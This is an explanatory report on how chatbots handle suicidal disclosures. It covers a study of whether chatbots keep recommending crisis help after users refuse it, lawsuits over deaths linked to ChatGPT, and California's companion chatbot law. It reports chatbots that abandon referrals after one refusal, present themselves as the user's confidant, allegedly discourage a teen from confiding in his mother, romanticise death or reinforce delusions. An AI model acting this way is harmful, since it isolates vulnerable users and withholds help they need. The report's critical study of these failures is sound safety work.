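Each conversation began with one of 15 disclosures of suicidal thoughts, written by clinicians at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and an intention to act. If the chatbot gave a referral, the simulated user declined it, and declined again after every reply that still contained one, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history, which tested whether the chatbot would return to the referral without a new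 disclosure.

Nepal and colleagues defined a referral broadly enough to include advice to be near another person. One language model checked for referrals during the conversations, and another later classified the replies in more detail. A member of the team also classified 100 of the replies, and 90.9 percent of the second model's judgements matched that person's.

Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7 percent of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific service, and 72.6 percent of the first replies also asked about the user's safety.

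The chatbots differed widely in how they responded after the first refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, the most of any chatbot. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average, 0.01, which amounts to one or two refusals across all 150 of its conversations. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help at the first refusal at least half the time. Across all chatbots, 27.4 percent of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

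| Chatbot | Conversations still containing a referral after ten refusals | Replies asking about safety while the user was refusing | Conversations with a new referral after the subject changed | Replies asking about safety after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
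| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5's persistence score makes it look more negligent than it was. The model asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal, and in three-quarters of its conversations it recommended help again after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did the latter. The score doesn't reflect this difference because the refusals stopped once a reply lacked a referral, so a chatbot that briefly paused its recommendations could score the same as one that had abandoned them.

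The chatbots were only slightly more persistent when the disclosure was more severe. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, Nepal and colleagues found that an intention to act was associated with 1.26 more refusals sustained than a passive wish to be dead. Severity had more effect after the subject changed, when 68.4 percent of conversations about an intention to act contained a new referral, compared with 40 percent of those about a passive wish.

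### Newer versions and the role of confidant

Nepal and colleagues could compare five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, and each newer version was less persistent. The two OpenAI pairs changed most, with average persistence falling by about half. Both Claude pairs were already close to zero. The Gemini pair fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but some of that drop came from blank replies. Excluding conversations that ended in a blank reply, the scores were 10.00 and 9.75.

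Despite lower persistence, two of the five newer versions gave a new referral more often than their predecessors after the subject changed. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 76 percent of conversations, compared with 58.7 percent for Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol did so slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three newer versions did so less often than their predecessors.

The data cannot explain the decline. Developers may have wanted to make their chatbots less repetitive, and Nepal and colleagues cite researchers who argue that safety training can be clinically unhelpful when it leads chatbots to offer crisis resources where they do not belong. OpenAI reported improvements in long conversations, but its newer models still gave up sooner in this test. A developer that counts only unsafe replies would not notice the change.

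Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. The correlation between persistence and this behaviour was -0.80, where -1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Less persistent chatbots had fewer replies in this part of the test, so the researchers also compared only the replies to the first refusal and found a correlation of -0.74.

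ChatGPT's replies to Adam in late March followed a similar pattern. But the correlation is based on only 17 chatbots, several of them closely related, and doesn't show that one behaviour causes the other. It also depends on the least reliable of the classifications. The study's model labelled 35 percent of a sample of replies as showing this behaviour, compared with 14.5 to 28 percent for three other models.

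The experiment covered short conversations in English with a user who had no personal history and never explained a refusal. A real person might hesitate, become angry or change their mind. Nepal and colleagues also used the models through an API, without the hidden instructions an app may add. They didn't test consumer safety features such as crisis notices or ChatGPT's alerts, so someone using the finished product might get help that the model's reply left out.

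The conversations averaged about 16 replies, so the loss of a referral after one refusal also doesn't show that safeguards weaken over months. But it does suggest another reason referrals might be missing from a long exchange. A user who talks to a chatbot for months has many chances to refuse help, and each refusal can remain in the context window or in memory. If one refusal is often enough to stop referrals, they could disappear early in the relationship without any gradual decline. Checking this in Adam's case would require the full log, including any times he declined help.

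### How persistent a chatbot should be

Stopping after one refusal is hard to defend. Nepal and colleagues note that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that many patients miss follow-up appointments after emergency care. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help. A person in danger can therefore be expected to refuse help at first, so a first refusal is poor evidence that they don't need it.

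The experiment does not show that a chatbot should repeat the same advice indefinitely. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, but it rarely asked about the user's safety, and it offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7 percent of its replies to refusals. Its replies varied, so it was not just displaying a fixed warning. A person who has said several times that they can't talk to anyone else might feel dismissed by another recommendation and close the app. Others might accept help on the sixth attempt. The experiment had no real users, so it can't show which response is more common.

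The results of Liao and colleagues also show that persistence in recommending help is different from safety. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of conversations with at least five harmful flags in their test, but its persistence was close to zero in the later test. A chatbot can stop recommending help without validating suicidal reasoning or giving method information, and it can also repeat a crisis number and give dangerous advice in the same reply. Developers need to test for both failures.

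It might be better to ask why the person has refused help. This is part of gatekeeper training, which teaches non-clinicians to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. Someone may fear the cost, a police visit or a parent's reaction, and each fear needs a different answer. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2 percent) asked about such barriers.

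Such a question might have helped Adam on 27 March, when ChatGPT advised him not to confide in his mother. ChatGPT could have asked what had gone wrong when he talked to her, which might have led him to try again with her or to turn to his father, a doctor or a crisis line. Pierre and Setzer had both already seen a professional, so a chatbot might have asked them what would make it easier to contact that person again.

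GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to combining persistence with attention to the user. It urged outside help in 94.5 percent of its replies to refusals, asked about safety in 97 percent and nearly always offered to continue talking. But only 1.6 percent of these replies asked what was stopping the user from getting help. Luna's successor was much less persistent. No chatbot in the experiment combined persistence and attention to safety with clarity about its own limits and questions about what was stopping the user.

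When someone refuses a referral, a chatbot could ask what is stopping them and suggest a smaller step, such as texting a relative. It could bring up the referral again later in the conversation, and insist more firmly if the person disclosed a plan or an attempt. This would probably be better than a rule to repeat the referral a fixed number of times. The approach fits the principles of gatekeeper training, but nobody has yet shown that it leads more chatbot users to seek help. A trial would have to follow real people after the conversation, record whether they contacted anyone, and have clinicians available to intervene.

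## November 2025 to December 2026: later deaths, courts and laws

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company in California courts. The suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. Other families have sued since. If their complaints describe the same pattern as Adam's parents do, in which the chatbot mixed crisis referrals with harmful replies and then stopped making referrals, his case looks less like an exception.

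### Six later suits

| Person | Age | Who sued, and when | Model | Date of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Parents, November 2025 | GPT-4o | Between April and early November 2025 |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | Mother, November 2025 | GPT-4o | Between April and early November 2025 |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Father, November 2025 | GPT-4o | Between April and early November 2025 |
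| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Wife, November 2025 | GPT-4o | Between April and early November 2025 |
| A Canadian woman | Not given | Mother, June 2026 | Not given | Not given |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | Parents, October 2026 | Not named; probably newer than GPT-4o | 22 April 2026 |

Most of the details for the first four cases come from the memorandum in which the families' lawyers asked for the cases to be grouped, published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The memorandum's case summaries don't cover how long each person had used ChatGPT, when the chatbot first recommended outside help, or what it replied afterwards, so they can't show whether it stopped recommending outside help in any of the four cases.

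The memorandum attributes all five deaths it covers, including Adam's, to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". The published exchanges from Adam's case show a suicidal crisis but no delusions, so the phrase is probably a template. The memorandum shows other signs of haste, giving two ages for Enneking and listing a wrongful death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive. The lawyers also had a reason to stress what the cases share, because a California court groups suits only if they raise common questions. The five matching summaries are therefore much weaker evidence of a pattern than five independent accounts would be.

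Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm McGuireWoods. They attribute the change they describe to a new model, whereas OpenAI says the same model becomes less reliable as messages accumulate. Both explanations could be true, since a more agreeable model might also get worse faster. His full chat log could help distinguish them by showing whether the replies changed when GPT-4o arrived or only after he had used it for a long time.

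Lacey, the only minor among the four, began using ChatGPT for help, according to his family's lawsuit. The memorandum includes little about Enneking and Ceccanti beyond their ages, their relatives' names and the legal claims.

The lawyers make one general allegation that matches the earlier cases, which is that ChatGPT fails to use opportunities to intervene when a user expresses "moments of ambivalence or insight". The character Setzer talked to dismissed his doubts about dying, and on 7 April ChatGPT treated Adam's hope of a change as part of his plan. But on 10 March ChatGPT had supported Adam's hesitation, so even in his case it didn't fail every time. The memorandum gives no example of this failure from the four newer cases.

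All four died before OpenAI introduced age prediction, Trusted Contact and the safety notes in 2026, so their cases are not evidence of whether those features work. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, were relevant only to Lacey, and only if he was still alive then.

Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that, in the Canadian case, a mother had sued in California state court over her daughter's suicide. Its summary gives no date of death, length of use, model or referral, so it is unclear whether the daughter died before or after the new safeguards were introduced. Mathias Habib clearly died after several of them were in place.

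### Mathias Habib and a conversation about philosophy

Mathias lived in Rabieh, Lebanon. He was the youngest of five siblings and liked art, photography and hiking. For nearly three years he used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and questions about cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, according to the family's account in *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

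In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, to make sure it wasn't harmful. His family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and reinforced dark ideas about life and death. According to Focal News, the suit says ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas without being asked.

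At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. The suit alleges that the chatbot romanticised death, did not end the conversation and did not alert emergency services. His parents say it didn't notify them either. He died 23 days later. His parents also allege that on the day he died, ChatGPT helped him schedule a social media post.

LBCI and Focal News mention no referral in their accounts of these exchanges, but ChatGPT may still have made one. The family's main complaint, as the outlets report it, is that ChatGPT alerted nobody, and everything they allege would still fit if it had given a crisis number on 30 March. If it did, the log of the next 23 days would matter more, because it could show whether ChatGPT recommended help again.

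Mathias's case differs from the pattern Adam's parents describe. Adam disclosed suicidal thoughts in December, and the dangerous information allegedly followed in January. Mathias's parents say the harm began more than two months before any reported disclosure, in conversations that weren't about his own distress. Pierre's case is more like Mathias's, because it also began as a reasoned discussion of ideas. But Pierre had been anxious about the climate for two years, whereas Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing Mathias's family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems.

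Tech Justice Law adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. LBCI, also citing the family, reports that investigators named prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. The public has learned of these findings from one side of a lawsuit. An investigation that finds no diagnosed mental illness may also miss one that nobody had noticed. Adam's parents, for example, had no idea that he was suicidal. A growing interest in bleak philosophy could be an early sign of distress as well as a cause.

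His father told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek term for happiness or a life well lived. The count supports the claim that these conversations kept returning to one subject, but a harmless lesson on Greek ethics would also use both words often. The order of the messages would be more useful, because it would show whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced each darker idea.

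Most of OpenAI's safeguards against suicide depend on detecting signs of it. A discussion of Nietzsche contains little that a moderation classifier would flag, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of schoolwork. This is a reasonable defence of letting ChatGPT discuss philosophy with a teenager, but a weaker one if the chatbot kept steering a 15-year-old towards despair. That would be an example of the gradual drift that Cheng, Kang and colleagues had warned about.

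The defence is much weaker after 30 March, when Mathias asked an explicit question. His family says ChatGPT knew he was 15, and his mother said it had "twenty-three days to warn a mother". OpenAI's alerts to parents worked only for linked accounts, and no published report says the Habibs had linked theirs. His father told Focal News that the family felt Mathias was "totally safe" and never worried about the technology, and parents with no reason to worry are unlikely to set up an alert.

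Tech Justice Law says the grouped litigation is about GPT-4o, but OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT more than six weeks before Mathias's disclosure. If he was using the ordinary app, a newer model wrote the replies of 30 March and 22 April. His case could then test whether the improvements OpenAI had reported for its newer models protected an actual user. His lawyers would also find it harder to rely on evidence about GPT-4o's rushed release.

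### Where *Raine v. OpenAI* and the grouped cases stand

KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. *Raine v. OpenAI* was then 15 months old. There is no known trial date, jury verdict or ruling on whether the complaints are legally sufficient in that case or any of the suits grouped with it.

Grouping the lawsuits caused part of the delay. The order of 3 February 2026 barred the parties from filing motions over evidence or continuing to argue over whether the complaints were adequate until a trial judge took over. They still had to discuss outstanding requests for documents in good faith. The order also made OpenAI's separate request for a pause unnecessary, so the court cancelled the hearing on it. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which is suing over a woman's killing by her son, had opposed the grouping.

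Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, MLex reported. He warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate. By then both OpenAI and Microsoft were defendants.

The group has also grown, from eight cases in the original request to 33 by December. For the first eight, the lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They would question many of the same employees in every case, which is the best argument for preparing the cases together.

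The memorandum cites a California appeals court ruling that grouped cases need not be tried together or in the same court. A jury could therefore hear about a single death, with evidence on that person's history and messages. Its verdict might encourage settlements in other cases, but it couldn't establish what ChatGPT told anyone else.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. First County Bank is suing OpenAI in state court for Adams's estate, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state suit. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in a ruling on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, because whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the killing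 is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the suicide. The ruling let both suits continue and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

### The disputed legal questions

OpenAI's broadest argument is that ChatGPT isn't a product. Its filings in the grouped cases call it a "software based service", according to National Law Review. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means a family has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. Strict liability generally doesn't apply to services.

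National Law Review expects the cases to be decided by whether ChatGPT is a product. That seems too strong, because the families also claim negligence, which can apply to a company providing a service. If OpenAI wins on this question, the families would lose their easiest route but not necessarily their cases. Conway's ruling in Setzer's case, which treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, doesn't bind a California court. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT isn't a product in October 2026, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

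A related dispute is whether a product liability claim requires a physical injury. A Mondaq analysis written from the defendants' viewpoint cites a federal ruling against people who claimed that the gambling company DraftKings had made them addicted. The court held that New York law does require a physical injury. A death meets that requirement, but if a California court took the same view, some of the surviving ChatGPT users who are suing over delusions might not meet it.

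Foreseeability is whether a company should have expected this general kind of harm. OpenAI called Adam's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, but each later death makes that position harder to defend. By the time of Mathias's disclosure, OpenAI had published its admission about long exchanges and its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. It could still argue that a boy's questions about Marcus Aurelius gave it no reason to expect suicide. That argument could apply to January and February, but not easily to the period after 30 March.

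Causation may be the hardest question for the families. Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening cause, an independent act that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. A California appeal court set out the main exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* in 1960. A careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could control it. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

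These exceptions may explain some of the lawyers' choices. A claim that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder suggests that the person had lost control. The Raines changed their allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could help them use the more generous rule, although deliberately relaxing a safeguard isn't the same as intending to distress someone. The lawyers haven't publicly given either reason.

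Under this rule, the best evidence for Adam's parents could also help OpenAI. His hesitation in March and his wish for someone to find out suggest that a safer reply might have changed what he did, but OpenAI could cite the same messages as signs that he could still control the impulse. The legal test seems poorly suited to suicidal crises, in which a person may plan carefully, hesitate and still be seriously impaired.

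In four of the suits, Shamblin's, Enneking's, Lacey's and Ceccanti's, the families also rely on a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The suits are civil cases, but the lawyers are using a doctrine called negligence per se, which lets a breach of a safety law support a finding of carelessness. The difficulty is that they would probably have to show that a person or company acted deliberately, even if a chatbot's reply counts as encouragement in the ordinary sense.

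The final dispute is about the families' claim that OpenAI didn't warn users, or the parents of minors, about known risks. A manufacturer may have to warn customers about a danger in its product. Mathias's father told Focal News that his son wouldn't have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk. The boy's first question, whether Stoicism was a cult, gives this some support because it suggests that he took such dangers seriously. OpenAI had published its admission about long exchanges on its blog, but few teenagers read company blogs.

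The other duty is to warn someone else about a particular user. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that courts shouldn't hold it to the standard that makes psychotherapists warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats. The distinction is reasonable, because a therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and sees far fewer people. But the argument concerns threats to others, so winning it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI should have alerted Mathias's parents. OpenAI already employs reviewers who contact some parents about self-harm, which makes it harder for the company to argue that such a warning is impractical. The families would still have to show that the law requires one.

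### State suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the day the Habib family filed its suit, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight more state lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed separately.

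The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Their examples of harm include promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it, as well as giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also say that users can easily get around some of the guardrails. They object to OpenAI's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app, and they say the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion make users dependent.

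These suits could reveal more than the families' suits do about what companies said and knew about their chatbots' crisis responses, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations would be central. If tests from well before August 2025 showed that crisis responses got seriously worse as conversations grew longer, and OpenAI was assuring parents at the time that ChatGPT was safe, the states would have a strong argument. OpenAI could respond that it disclosed the weakness itself.

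The nine states' suits are allegations and do not confirm the families' accounts. Because the eight October complaints share passages, they are closer to one investigation than to eight. Nine courts applying different state laws could also reach different conclusions.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. Character.AI and Chai clearly meet this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, because the law exempts only chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and many people also use ChatGPT for company.

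An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI. During a continuing interaction, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

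If this law had applied earlier, Setzer's repeated statements in 2023 should have triggered a referral, and so should Pierre's disclosures if he had lived in California. The law would have changed less for Adam, who did receive referrals. Its ban on suicide content is more relevant to him, but the ban is worded as a requirement to have a protocol. The law doesn't specify how well the protocol must work after thousands of messages or require the company to test long exchanges.

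If a user declines a referral, the law does not require the chatbot to repeat it, ask why the user refused or involve anyone else. A company could display the same notification after every disclosure, or argue that one notification was enough. The referral requirement therefore wouldn't distinguish between the chatbots that gave up after one refusal in the tests by Nepal and colleagues and those that persisted.

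New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. It requires AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, but it also does not cover what to do if the user refuses. The Australian codes, as eSafety described them, likewise cover giving help but not what to do when someone refuses it.

From 1 July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report annually to its Office of Suicide Prevention. They will have to state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Like OpenAI's count of its referrals to Adam, the total won't show how often users disclosed suicidal thoughts or what the chatbot told them after a referral. The reports would be more useful if they included how often users declined the referral, whether the chatbot recommended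 help again, and how often a harmful reply followed.
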